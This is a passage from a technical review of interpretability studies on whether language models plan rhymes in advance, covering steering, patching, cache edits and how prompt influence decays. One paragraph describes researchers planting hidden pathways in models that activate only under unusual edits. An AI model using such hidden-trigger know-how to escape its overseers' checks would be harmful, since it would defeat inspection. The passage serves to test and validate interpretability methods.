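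Lindsey and colleagues don't say how often the unedited model ended these poems on "rabbit" or "green", but the rate is almost certainly close to zero, so the response is about 0.7. The scoring may have been lenient, since one of the lines they print as a success ends in "hare". Their technique also holds activations at fixed values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees some of the changes in other features, so they treat the model's actual output as the best evidence.

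The edit worked only at the line break, but the sweep across positions mainly tested where an injected "green" takes effect. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active only at the line break, so they could not be suppressed anywhere else. Features for the sound of the rhyme were active one step earlier, on the "it" of "grab it", and the sweep did not edit them. Claude may hold candidate words at the line break, but editing at another position might also change the rhyme.

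### Steering 23 open models

Maar and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, and used 85 from each family to compute steering vectors and the other 20 for testing. For every model and pair of families, they steered a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, with m = 1.5. They tried all layers and kept the combination of layer and position that worked best.

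Steering at the last word redirected the rhyme in every model. In most of them, the steered model used the new rhyme family about as often as the unsteered model used the original one. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where it worked slightly less well than steering at the last word.

Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To measure this effect, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete the remaining text, here "Soaring above bathed in a golden". Nothing in that text indicates that a rhyme is due. If the model had chosen the earlier words without regard to the rhyme,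 the new word should fall in the right rhyme family only at the chance rate, which they estimated from how often the other families appeared. All 23 models exceeded this rate without steering, and with steering the completions favoured the new family nearly as strongly.

Two simpler mechanisms could also produce this result. Rhyme families such as "night", "light" and "bright" share a subject as well as a sound, so a steering vector may introduce the subject, and a line about light tends to end in a word about light. Alternatively, the model may write without regard to the rhyme and end the line as soon as a rhyming word fits. Cutting the line just before that word would then leave text that suits the rhyme, even though the model didn't write it to lead there.

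Maar and colleagues have other evidence that is harder to explain by lucky stopping. They fed each model couplets it had written without steering, applied the steering vector, and found that the most likely next word changed at positions well before the end. They also steered models on questions whose answers take different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". In all 23 models, steering towards "heart" made "a" more common and "an" less common, so it affected a word that comes before the noun.

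In another test, Gemma3 27B was asked how many keys were left, and its answers began with "Now there", so "is" or "are" came before the number. For one question with the answer 3, steering with a vector at the question mark made the model write "is" 93 per cent of the time and "1" 58 per cent of the time. When the researchers typed "is" into the prompt instead, the model never answered "1", so the vector must have changed more than the verb. Steering had an unusually strong effect on this question. Across the test set, it changed 3 to 1 in only 9 per cent of cases and never changed 1 to 3.

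Steering towards a particular word was also much harder than steering towards a rhyme family. When Maar and colleagues tried to make a line end in "night" instead of "light", or the reverse, the target word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The open models may therefore represent the rhyme sound in advance, rather than a specific word as Claude does.

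### Where the rhyme can be changed

Ma and Rui compared probes and patches in the same 14 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to Llama-3.1-70B. Their probes could decode the coming rhyme at the line break of a couplet, but had failed at the same distance in general text. The advantage of the line break over the next position grew with model size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

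For patching, they wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line and included the start of the second. In one pair, the first line described a sudden sense of "fright" or "fear", and the second began "and hoped that". They patched one layer at a time, at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and sampled 20 completions per pair. When the state from the "fear" prompt replaced the one from the "fright" prompt, a model would write that someone "would appear", which rhymes with "fear".

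In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked well in the lower layers but stopped working around layer 30 of 62, where patching the line break began to work. At layer 33, patching the line break redirected 63 per cent of the rhymes, with rates from 40 to 90 per cent across the five pairs. Ma and Rui call this a handoff, meaning that the line break's hidden state by then contains a copy of the rhyme information and later positions rely on that copy. No other model showed a handoff. Patching the line break at all layers at once redirected 67 per cent of rhymes in Gemma-3-27B and no more than 7 per cent in any of the other 13 models. Patching the last word in the same way redirected at least three-quarters in the largest model of each family.

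Overwriting the hidden state at the last word with zeros, or with a state from a sentence about the weather, produced hardly any of the target rhymes. These controls were run only at the last word, but a general disturbance at the line break would be unlikely to produce the other prompt's particular rhyme. Steering showed the same pattern as patching, with rates at the line break of 85 to 95 per cent in Gemma-3-27B and near zero in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

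Ma and Rui then traced the handoff to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any single head at the line break did nothing, so they ranked the heads by their attention from the line break to the last word, which reached 0.99 for the top head, and patched several together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, while patching the top five redirected 46 per cent of rhymes.

A stricter version of the experiment isolated the path from the rhyme word through the heads to the line break. The first step was to run the original prompt with only the last word's state replaced and record the heads' outputs at the line break. These outputs were then inserted into an otherwise untouched run. The five heads redirected 57 per cent of rhymes, about nine-tenths of the rate achieved by replacing the whole state, and randomly chosen heads redirected none. Including more heads lowered the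 rate, to 32 per cent for 15 heads, but five prompt pairs are too few to conclude that exactly five heads are responsible.

### An edit that reached only the next word

The first report of Claude's planning site in small models was mistaken. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) applied suppression with injection to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, editing one token at a time in four-line poems that stopped just before the last word. In the main example, the probability of "around" rose from about 5 in 100 million to 0.457, but only when the edit was made at one particular token. The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the result for Claude. A correction in July 2026 explains that the effective token was the last one in the prompt, immediately before the rhyme, and that editing at the line break had no effect in either model.

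An edit at the last token has a horizon of one, so it can work even if the model has no plan. In the follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin repeated the sweep with randomly chosen features. In Gemma, all ten random features also had their largest effect on their own preferred words at the last token, though they never raised those words' probabilities above 4 in a million. The position of the peak therefore shows where an edit most affects the next word, and only its height gives information about rhyme features.

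To give the models something to plan, Jacopin next cut the prompts at the line break before the final line and sampled 8,640 complete lines, with and without edits. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing the natural rhyme and injecting "around" at the line break made "around" the first word of 703 out of 720 lines, up from none without the edit. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still ends on the poem's rhyme. The number of lines ending in the sound of "around" rose only from 21 to 38. As a response curve, the effect is 0.98 at the first word and 0.02 at the rhyme.

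Even the 0.02 may be spurious, because some of these lines repeated the injected word. Leaving out lines that ended on "around" reduced the comparison to 17 against 23, a difference that chance could easily produce. Jacopin also left out every line in which "around" occurred before the end. This turned the increase into a fall from 20 to 4, which Jacopin reads as a sign that steering removes rhymes the model would have found by itself. But the edit had put "around" at the start of 703 lines, so only 17 could still qualify. The comparison is meaningless because it excludes lines for something the edit caused.

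A second experiment did not use features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line, which sets the rhyme for the fourth, and copied the hidden state at the following line break from one poem into the other at every layer. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the patch. Gemma 2 2B kept to the poem's own rhyme in only 28 per cent of unpatched lines, so even a complete transfer could not have redirected many more than that. The patch produced the new rhyme in only 0.9 per cent of lines, however, and did not make the poem's own rhyme any rarer. The states at the two line breaks did differ according to the preceding word, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.925, but this difference had no detectable effect on the rhyme.

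This patching result comes from only one model, because Llama 3.2 1B rhymed too rarely on such poems to be worth testing. The result is consistent with Hanna and Ameisen's finding that planning is weakest in the smallest models, but it is not evidence about Claude.

### Rhyming by looking back

A model can rhyme without storing anything at the line break. Suppose it has written "and hoped that someone would" and needs a last word. An attention head at "would" can attend to "fear", copy information about its sound, and so raise the scores of words with that sound. The model also gives higher scores to words that make sense in the sentence, and "appear" both rhymes and makes sense.

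In such a model, patching the last word of the first line changes the rhyme, but patching the line break does not. A probe at the line break may still succeed, because attention there also gathers information from the preceding word. Ma and Rui raise this possibility, and it explains why their probes and patches disagree in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. In both models, patching the last word still changed the rhyme in deep layers, as expected if later positions keep attending to that word.

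Maar and colleagues found part of this mechanism in Gemma2 9B. They steered the model at the line break, recorded the outputs of the two heads that attend to the end of the first line, and inserted those outputs into unsteered runs. In four couplets, this reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect on the choice between two continuations, such as "every trick" and "sun and rain". The heads attend to both the last word and the line break, so this model combines information from the earlier word with information stored at the line break.

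A comparison in the same study may help explain why models differ. One sparse-autoencoder feature in Gemma2 9B activates on words that rhyme with "night" and on the line break after a first line that ends in such a word. It does not activate at the break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B activates on the words but not on the line break, and steering Llama at the line break doesn't work.

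### "Universal" planning and a single model

Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models as small as 1 billion parameters, but Ma and Rui find a causally active planning site at the line break in only one model. Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the two groups edited and counted.

| Study | Position edited | Edit | What counts as success | Result |
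|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Line break | Features | Injected word ends the line | 70 per cent in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Maar and colleagues | Last word or line break, whichever works best | Average difference | Line ends in the new rhyme family; earlier words suit it | All 23 models |
| Ma and Rui | Line break and last word, separately | Whole state | Line ends in the new rhyme | Line break in 1 of 14 models; last word in most |
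| Jacopin | Line break | Features, then whole state | Line ends in the new rhyme | No clear effect in small models |

At the line break, both large comparisons find a strong effect in Gemma3 27B and little or none in smaller Gemma 3 models, Qwen3 or Llama 3. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma2 9B at the line break, but it was not among the 14 models Ma and Rui tested. The word "universal" is based on results at the last word of the first line, where Ma and Rui also found strong effects in all but the smallest models. Taken literally, Ma and Rui's definition of a planning site would include those last words too, because it covers any position where a patch redirects the rhyme.

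The effect of editing the last word's state is weak evidence of planning. In the lowest layers, that state contains little besides the word itself, so replacing "fright" with "fear" there is nearly the same as retyping the prompt. Any model that can rhyme will change its rhyme in response, including one that selects the rhyme only when it needs it. The case for universal planning therefore depends on the changes to the intermediate words, but attention to the earlier rhyme word could explain some of those too. A model that attends to that word at every step could favour "golden" because "light" often follows it, without having already selected an ending.

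In nearly all the models tested, the rhyme word influences the line before its end, but very few models depend on a copy of it at the line break. Nobody knows why those few differ, and tokenization alone does not explain it. Gemma models split a comma and the following line break into two tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama models merge them, but the smaller Gemma 3 models also split them and show no handoff.

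### How hard to push

A null result from steering or injection may only mean that the edit was too weak or used the wrong feature. Jacopin tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 100 in seven combinations of model, feature dictionary and rhyme. The best strength ranged from 1 to 25, and in one combination the effect shrank steadily as the strength increased. Choosing a different feature for the same word raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline probability, though the resulting probability was still below 1 per cent. In another experiment on Claude, Lindsey and colleagues replaced a feature for antonyms with one for synonyms, and the output changed only when the new feature reached about four times its natural activity.

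The way an experiment scores its outcome can also hide an effect. Jacopin counted a success only when the target became the most likely word, and the first six methods tried on Gemma 2 2B, which included injecting features and patching the last token of the prompt, produced none. But the patch clearly affected the model, since it lowered by 9.72 the score (before conversion to probabilities) of the model's preferred word. A continuous measure would have registered this change, whether or not the rhyme moved in the intended direction.

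Jacopin also questions the use of one multiplier for 23 models. The average difference between rhyme families has a length of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so m = 1.5 means very different amounts of change. This objection is weaker than it looks, because hidden states differ in size between models, and a multiple of the natural difference is a sensible unit that changes each model's states in proportion to their own variation. When trying to repeat the steering result, Jacopin also fixed the layer at 80 per cent of the model's depth, while Maar and colleagues searched all layers and found that steering affects the last word mostly in the lower ones.

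Patching does not require choosing a strength, and it inserts a vector that the model actually produced. But the surrounding states come from a different run, so the combination may never occur naturally.

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026) studied this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could switch on when an edit caused unusual activity in later layers. Because they could turn the pathways off, Liu and Chen knew which edits depended on them.

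They first tested whether such edits could be identified by their distance from natural states. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing in all four models, because the edits that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural states than the others. The Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results. Reporting an edited state's distance from natural ones is therefore useful as a description, but it can't show that an experiment is valid.

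Their own test repeats the edited run while holding every later neuron within the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test reliably exposed pathways that drove individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

Edits that Liu and Chen had optimised to produce the desired answer were the most vulnerable to planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81 to 100 per cent of the successful ones worked mainly through these pathways when the pathways drove neurons out of their normal range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful edits depended on neurons outside their normal range, but the figure was about 30 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B for one kind of optimised edit on a grammar task.

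The rhyme experiments used edits that were not trained in this way, which makes their results safer. But choosing the best layer, feature or strength by its effect on the output is a mild form of the same search, and nobody has yet applied a test like Liu and Chen's to rhymes. Steering and patching agree in Gemma-3-27B, which gives some protection because the two methods disturb the state differently.

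### Routes that stand in for one another

A patch at one position leaves every other source of the same information intact. Suppose two sources determine whether the model writes the old rhyme or a new one, and their contributions to the log-odds of the old rhyme add up. The last word of the first line contributes 4 and the line break contributes 2. Without a patch, the log-odds are 6, and the model writes the new rhyme in 0.2 per cent of lines.

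| Edit | Log-odds of old rhyme | Lines with new rhyme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0.2 per cent |
| Erase the rhyme information at the line break | 4 | 1.8 per cent |
| Patch the line break | 2 | 12 per cent |
| Patch both sources | −6 | 99.8 per cent |

The line break supplies a third of the evidence in this example, yet erasing it changes the text in fewer than 2 lines out of 100. Patching changes the text more often because it adds evidence for the new rhyme as well as removing evidence for the old one. In either case, measuring log-odds would reveal the line break's contribution, whereas counting rhymes in a small sample could easily miss it.

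Gemma3 27B has backup routes of this kind. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. The model rhymed well when either remained available and poorly when neither did. When attention to the last word was blocked, the line break itself could presumably still attend to that word, since it would otherwise have had nothing to pass on. So the model can rhyme without the line break, even though it is the one model where Ma and Rui found a strong effect there. The two results are compatible because a contradictory state at the line break gives later positions wrong information, but if they can't attend to the line break at all, they can use the rhyme word instead.

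Later components may also compensate for an edit. Liu and Chen mention this self-repair as a complication for any method of this type. When it happens, the measured response reflects both the state's normal contribution and the network's reaction to losing it.

Jacopin's patching result has the same limitation. It shows that the line break in Gemma 2 2B has no noticeable influence on the rhyme when the last word of the third line is intact. The line break may still hold a spare copy of the rhyme information that the model would use if it couldn't attend to that word. Blocking attention from the final line to that word and then patching the line break would show whether it does.

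## Influence carried by stored states and influence carried by written text

Counting rhymes in lines the model writes freely measures the combined influence of stored states and written text. To separate the two, an experimenter has to run the model over text generated in a different run.

### Splitting the total effect

Let Y(e, w) be the average outcome at some horizon. The first argument, e, is 1 if the edit is present in the model's states and 0 if it isn't. The second, w, is 1 if the words between the edit and the outcome come from edited runs and 0 if they come from unedited runs. The total effect then splits into two comparisons:

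Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] + [Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)].

The first bracket is the state-carried part. Both of its terms use words from edited runs, but only one has the edit in its states. The second bracket is the text-carried part. The model is unedited in both of its terms, but it reads words from edited runs in the first and words from unedited runs in the second.

Suppose an edit raises the probability that the next word is A from 0.5 to 0.9. Without the edit, a later word has a probability of 0.8 after A and 0.2 otherwise. The edit also directly adds 0.05 to both of these probabilities.

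| Edit in the states | Source of the words | Chance of the later word |
|---|---|---|
| No | Unedited runs | 0.50 |
| No | Edited runs | 0.74 |
| Yes | Unedited runs | 0.55 |
| Yes | Edited runs | 0.79 |

The second row, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2. The total effect is 0.29. The text carries 0.24 of it and the stored states carry 0.05. An experimenter who forced the same text on both runs would measure only the 0.05, about a sixth of the total.

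The split is unique here because the edit adds the same amount after every word. If it added 0.10 after A and nothing otherwise, the total would be 0.33. The state-carried part would be 0.09 if averaged over words from edited runs, leaving 0.24 for the text-carried part, or 0.05 if averaged over words from unedited runs, leaving 0.28. Both splits are valid, so a study has to report which runs the words came from.

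At horizon 1, no words come between the edit and the measured output, so stored states carry the whole effect. Written text can carry influence only after the edit has changed a word through those states.

### One text, two caches

A model's key-value cache holds the keys and values it stores for earlier tokens. An experimenter can keep the cache from an edited run, then build a second cache by passing the same tokens through the unedited model. Both caches cover the same text, but only the first was computed with the edit.

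Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, used this comparison to study whether models act on internal states associated with good or bad feelings. They built a steering vector from the difference between a model's average states on passages about, for example, contentment or relief and on passages about distress or dread. The model then "visited" two zones with meaningless names, six times each, and wrote a few sentences about its experience on every visit. The researchers steered it during visits to one zone, switched the steering off and asked it to choose a zone. They measured the choice by

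m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone).

The value of m with the second, unsteered cache is the text-carried effect, and the difference between m with the original cache and that value is the state-carried effect. Both effects grew with steering strength. Steering along random directions of the same size produced much smaller state-carried effects, centred near zero. The state-carried effect was robust in five of the seven models. One of the exceptions was Gemma-3-27B, the model in which Ma and Rui found the rhyme handoff, so a model that relies on stored states in one task may not do so in another.

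In a second design, the model wrote all its passages without steering, and the researchers steered it only while it processed the finished text to build the cache. This measures the effect of the stored states when the text comes from unsteered runs, Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0), whereas the first design measures it when the text comes from steered runs. The results were close, which suggests that the effects of the stored states and the written text roughly add up.

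These experiments show that stored states can influence a choice several turns later when the text is held fixed. They don't give a response curve, because the steering covered half the conversation and the model chose only once, at the end. In the OLMo-2-32B family, the effect carried by stored states was small after the model was trained on example answers and emerged mainly when it was trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

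*Latent Introspection* (2026) uses a similar design to test whether models can detect an earlier edit. The experimenters add a concept vector to layers 21 to 42 of a 64-layer Qwen model while it processes a fixed first exchange, remove the vector, and then ask about the injection. Since the text doesn't reveal the concept and the vector is no longer being added, a correct detection has to rely on the cache.

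The same logic applies across two tokens. In *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), an edit just before a numerical answer leaves the first digit unchanged, and the experimenters exchange selected cache entries between edited and unedited runs before the model processes that digit. Any resulting change in the scores for the second digit comes from the exchanged entries. For one held-out prompt, the edited coordinates still influenced the scores, but the answer remained 17 in every test, which shows that an effect carried by stored states can be measurable without changing any text.

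### A prompt fading under fixed text

The most detailed curve of state-carried influence over distance comes from Xiang, who compared pairs of prompts followed by the same passage. The basic quantity is the prompt offset. For prompts x and x′ and a continuation c, it is the difference between the hidden states at layer l,

Δ(t; c) = h(x′ followed by c, t) − h(x followed by c, t),

averaged over a window of 16 tokens centred t tokens into the continuation.

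A raw offset can be misleading because part of it depends on the passage. Xiang defines the signal as the part common to all passages. The natural estimate averages the offset over passages and squares the result, but on average this is too high by the variance of the offset divided by the number of passages. Suppose one coordinate of the offset averages 0.1, with a variance of 0.08 between passages. With eight passages, the squared average has an expected value of 0.02 instead of 0.01. This bias matters most at long distances, where the true signal is small and the bias could be mistaken for a plateau.

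To remove the bias, Xiang multiplies offsets from two different passages and averages over all such pairs:

S(t) = 1/(d n(n − 1)) × Σ Σ Δⱼ(t; cₐ) Δⱼ(t; c_b) / σⱼ².

The sums run over the d coordinates j and over all ordered pairs of different passages a and b among the n available. Dividing by σⱼ², the variance of coordinate j across passages near the start, keeps coordinates with large values from dominating. Chance variation in one passage is unrelated to that in another, so it averages out of the product. Because the signal is a squared quantity, if it falls as t^(−2α), the offset falls as t^(−α).

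The main experiment used 100 pairs of prompts for each of four kinds of difference: one changed word, a paraphrase, a translation into French, and an unrelated sentence. Each pair had eight continuations from Wikipedia. The models were small, with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the passages extended to 1,024 or 2,048 tokens.

In trained models, the offset fell fastest in the first two layers, where the exponents were mostly between 0.7 and 1. In deeper layers they were about 0.55 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.6, doubling the distance leaves 2^(−0.6), or 66 per cent, of the offset. The offset falls to a tenth when the distance grows by a factor of 10^(1/0.6), or about 46, so an offset measured 20 tokens after the prompt would reach a tenth of its size roughly 930 tokens after the prompt.

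The size of a change to the prompt had little effect on how quickly its influence faded. In the last measured layer of the smallest model, the exponent was 0.69 for a single changed word and 0.70 for an unrelated sentence. The larger change starts with a larger offset, but both offsets shrink by about the same fraction over the same distance. The effects of paraphrases and translations faded somewhat more slowly.

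### Dilution and relay

Suppose attention were spread evenly over all visible tokens. A prompt of P tokens would then receive a share of

P / (P + t)

at distance t. For a 28-token prompt, this is half after 28 tokens and 2.7 per cent after 1,000. Xiang calls this shrinking share dilution. It is the only process at work in the first layer, where the continuation's tokens haven't yet absorbed anything from the prompt.

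From the second layer on, a position can also read earlier continuation tokens that have already read the prompt. This is relay, and it slows the decay because the number of tokens carrying a trace of the prompt grows with the text. Xiang studies it in a simplified network with even attention, in which layer l multiplies what it reads by a constant gₗ:

δₗ(i) = δₗ₋₁(i) + gₗ/(P + i) × [P + δₗ₋₁(1) + … + δₗ₋₁(i)].

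Here δₗ(i) is the size of the offset at the i-th continuation token, starting from δ₀ = 0. The P in brackets represents reading the prompt directly, and the sum represents relay. The first layer gives g₁P/(P + i), which is pure dilution. The second gives approximately

P/(P + i) × [g₁ + g₂ + g₁g₂ ln((P + i)/P)].

The logarithm comes from relay. Fitting this model to an untrained network gave g₁ = g₂ = 0.66. With P = 28, the second-layer offset 1,000 tokens later is 0.079, of which 0.043 arrives by relay. Each further layer adds another power of the logarithm, so the offset fades more slowly in deeper layers of untrained networks.

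Training weakens relay. In the smallest model, the exponent in the last measured layer rose from 0.41 to 0.68 between training steps 128 and 512, after at most about a billion tokens. Attention sinks, which are positions such as the first token that attract attention without carrying much information, developed later, so they can't have started the change. By the end of training, the direct and relayed parts partly cancel each other, and their separate sizes are no longer informative.

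The effect of editing a single state would decline differently from the effect of changing a prompt. If attention is spread evenly, a state at position n receives 1/(n + k) of the attention from a position k tokens later. For an edit at position 1,000, this share only halves over the next 1,000 tokens. Xiang's prompts come at the very beginning, so the same distance dilutes them much more. An edit late in a long text should therefore have a smaller effect that declines more slowly, and Xiang's exponents can't be used to predict it.

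### The bound

Xiang also proves that the offset must eventually vanish. For a network with L layers,

δ(t) ≤ C × P × (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t.

The constant C depends on the network's weights but not on t or P. The proof requires attention scores to be bounded, which limits how strongly a head can favour the prompt over other tokens. It also requires the states entering each normalisation step to stay away from zero, because normalising a very short vector can magnify a tiny difference. Xiang checked the second condition on the measured sequences and found that it held, although by a small margin in one layer of a Qwen model.

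This theorem implies that state-carried influence falls at least as fast as 1/t in the long run, apart from powers of a logarithm. However, the bound rules out almost nothing at any length anyone has measured. Setting both C and P to 1 in a 12-layer model gives a bound of about 10¹¹ at 1,000 tokens, and the real constant is far larger. The bound becomes informative only when t is well above P × e^D, where D is the gap between the highest and lowest attention scores. D was about 17 in the early layers of the smallest trained model, so with a 28-token prompt, the text would have to be more than half a billion tokens long for the bound to be informative.

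The measured exponents below 1 are therefore consistent with the theorem but do not follow from it. The simplified relay model explains the untrained curves quite well, but no comparable theory predicts the exponents of 0.55 to 0.7 for trained networks.

### The attention-boost test

If the prompt fades because its share of attention shrinks, restoring the share should stop the fading. Xiang tested this by adding log(n/P) to the attention scores of prompt tokens, where n is the number of visible tokens. In the smallest trained model, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25 in the last measured layer and from 0.56 to 0.11 in the sixth.

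For a placebo, Xiang boosted a stretch of the same length at the start of the continuation. The exponents then fell only to 0.53 and 0.34. The placebo had some effect probably because those tokens had already absorbed information from the prompt. Both boosts raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, by 16 per cent for the prompt and 10 per cent for the placebo.

Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting, but the test doesn't establish this because the boost is so strong. If attention is otherwise even, the boost gives the prompt a share of (P + t)/(P + 2t), which never falls below half. With that much attention on the prompt, a model would presumably retain it even if something other than dilution had caused the forgetting. The placebo comparison does support the narrower claim that attention to the prompt controls how much of it remains in the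 states.

A milder boost can change what a model writes. Xiang told Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct to answer only in French and let it write 2,048 tokens. Using the added term at half strength raised the share of answers entirely in French from 31 to 94 per cent. In a larger model, a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text and had the same average size, so the benefit comes from extra attention rather than from exactly cancelling dilution.

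### Power law or exponential decay

Marklová and colleagues measured the same kind of influence in token probabilities by rescoring a model's poems under other prompts. In the notation above, this holds the words fixed and changes only the states. Over positions 10 to 100, they fitted the average absolute change in probability with

0.0427 e^(−0.0083t) + 0.0016.

Under exponential decay, each new token removes the same fraction of the remaining influence, whereas under dilution the hundredth token removes a smaller fraction than the tenth. The table compares the two kinds of decay, with the effect at 10 tokens set to 100 per cent.

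| Distance in tokens | Power law, exponent 0.6 | Exponential part alone | Exponential with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 66% | 92% | 92% |
| 100 | 25% | 47% | 49% |
| 500 | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.03% | 4% |

The exponential has practically vanished by 1,000 tokens unless it has a floor, in which case it ends up close to the power law. A researcher who measures the curve only over a short range may therefore mistake the slow tail of a power law for a permanent plateau, or fit a power law to an effect that has levelled off.

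The estimates for individual prompts vary so much that 100 tokens can establish little about the decay. Across 12 combinations of writing and rating prompts for the same Llama model, the fitted half-life of the decaying part ranged from 12 to 77 tokens, and the floor from 0.004 to 0.025. Marklová and colleagues describe these parameters as relatively chaotic. Xiang's distances span two orders of magnitude, which makes the power law more credible, but it isn't exact either. The decay slowed at the longest distances in the smaller Qwen model, and shuffling the continuation's sentences lowered the exponent in Pythia-1b's last layer by about a tenth.

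The two studies also average differently. One averages absolute changes in probability, which can't cancel, while Xiang's averaging removes any part of the offset whose direction varies from passage to passage. When Xiang averaged the squared offsets instead, the exponents in the deeper layers of the smallest trained model fell from 0.58–0.67 to 0.52–0.57, so the overall size of the prompt's influence lasts longer than the part that is the same in every text.

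Rescoring can also measure how differently two prompts affect the model's writing. If the model wrote the texts under the first prompt, the average of log p₁ − log p₂ at a position estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two next-token distributions. Summing these averages over all positions estimates the divergence between the distributions of whole texts. This requires no text written under the second prompt, but rare tokens with a very low p₂ can make the estimate noisy.

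*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a study of models that reason in internal vectors instead of written words, gives another reason that fixed text reduces noise. Altering one reasoning step may leave a short sampled answer unchanged, or the answer may change by chance, so the study compares the probabilities that the model assigns to each token of the correct answer with and without the alteration.

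### Positions where the prompt matters

An average over all tokens at a given distance can hide a few large effects. In Xiang's experiment, the Wikipedia passages were unrelated to the prompts, so attending to the prompts would have done little to help the model predict them. In a preliminary run, continuations the model wrote from the prompt gave exponents within 0.1 of those for human text, which partly addresses this concern. But even in a relevant continuation, most tokens may not depend on the prompt.

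Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, looked at the tokens that do. They took prompts containing a rule to follow or evidence to report, changed only the content of that passage, and scored the same response under both versions. For a response y₁, …, y_T, the shift is

Σ [log p(yₜ | original prompt, earlier tokens) − log p(yₜ | changed prompt, earlier tokens)].

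Stored states again carry this effect, which is summed here over the response. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the passage's influence was concentrated at tokens where the model fixed its choice of a format, an item or a fact.

The researchers then let the models write freely while removing what attention adds from the passage's positions. The first word to change was usually one that the passage strongly influenced. Of the responses that had followed the required format, fewer than 5 per cent still did, and of the answers that had reported the evidence correctly, only 10 to 17 per cent still did. The models could still read their own earlier words, but these were rarely enough to replace the prompt.

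A prompt's average effect can fade while a few later words still depend completely on the prompt. A power law for the average hidden state is therefore limited evidence about a stored rhyme, whose effect should appear mainly at one word.

### What survives in free generation

Xiang also let models write freely after different prompts and trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from the words in a short window of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it could still detect the prompt's language. Its accuracy for language was 81 per cent with Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84 per cent with Pythia-160m, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

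When the text was held fixed, though, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as that of a single changed word. Xiang concludes that the text carries the language forward. A French prompt makes the first words French, and those words make further French words more likely. Even so, between 4 and 11 of every 32 Qwen texts switched language partway through.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence comes from only three sets of prompts, and a classifier that counts words in such short windows could easily miss a surviving detail. A more direct test would be to delete the French prompt and check whether the model still continues the text in French, much as Maar and colleagues removed the first line of a couplet before asking for the rhyme.

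A weak effect carried by stored states can also become a strong effect carried by text. If a difference in the states gives each token a 0.1 per cent chance of changing, at least one of the next 1,000 tokens will change 63 per cent of the time, and after that the texts may diverge. Xiang's theorem doesn't rule this out, because its bound for each token shrinks roughly as 1/t, and the sum of those bounds grows without limit.

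### Brief edits with lasting effects

Steering usually continues throughout generation, which makes it hard to tell how long the effect of any one edit lasts. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only one or five tokens, starting with the last token of the prompt, a method they call Prefix Steering. Across five tasks and four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, it often kept much of the effect of continuous steering while doing less damage to the models' general abilities.

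In one example, steering only the last prompt token made the model begin its reply to a dangerous request with "Sorry" and continue with a refusal. An obvious explanation is that the model continued from the written "Sorry", since few texts that begin this way go on to give instructions. The opening word less easily explains why steering also affected whether a model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a box or in plain text, since that answer came after all the reasoning. The cache may have preserved the formatting instruction, or the model may have mentioned the format while reasoning and then followed what it had written.

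Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing state can give an attention head exactly the output it would have produced with an extra prompt token. They also calculate how strong an edit at one position must be to replace weaker edits at many. If each of the many edits has strength λ, the single edit needs approximately

λ × (total attention weight on the many positions) / (attention weight on the one).

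If all positions received equal attention, a single edit would need a strength of 12.8 to replace 128 edits of strength 0.1. These results describe the state route, with the surrounding states held fixed. They show that a single edit can act like a prompt through attention, but not that it does so hundreds of tokens later in free generation. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that their behavioural experiments don't distinguish between the two routes.

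Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, edited the cache itself. After the model had processed the prompt, they changed the stored keys and values at one position, in every layer:

K ← K + c₁ × (average key difference)
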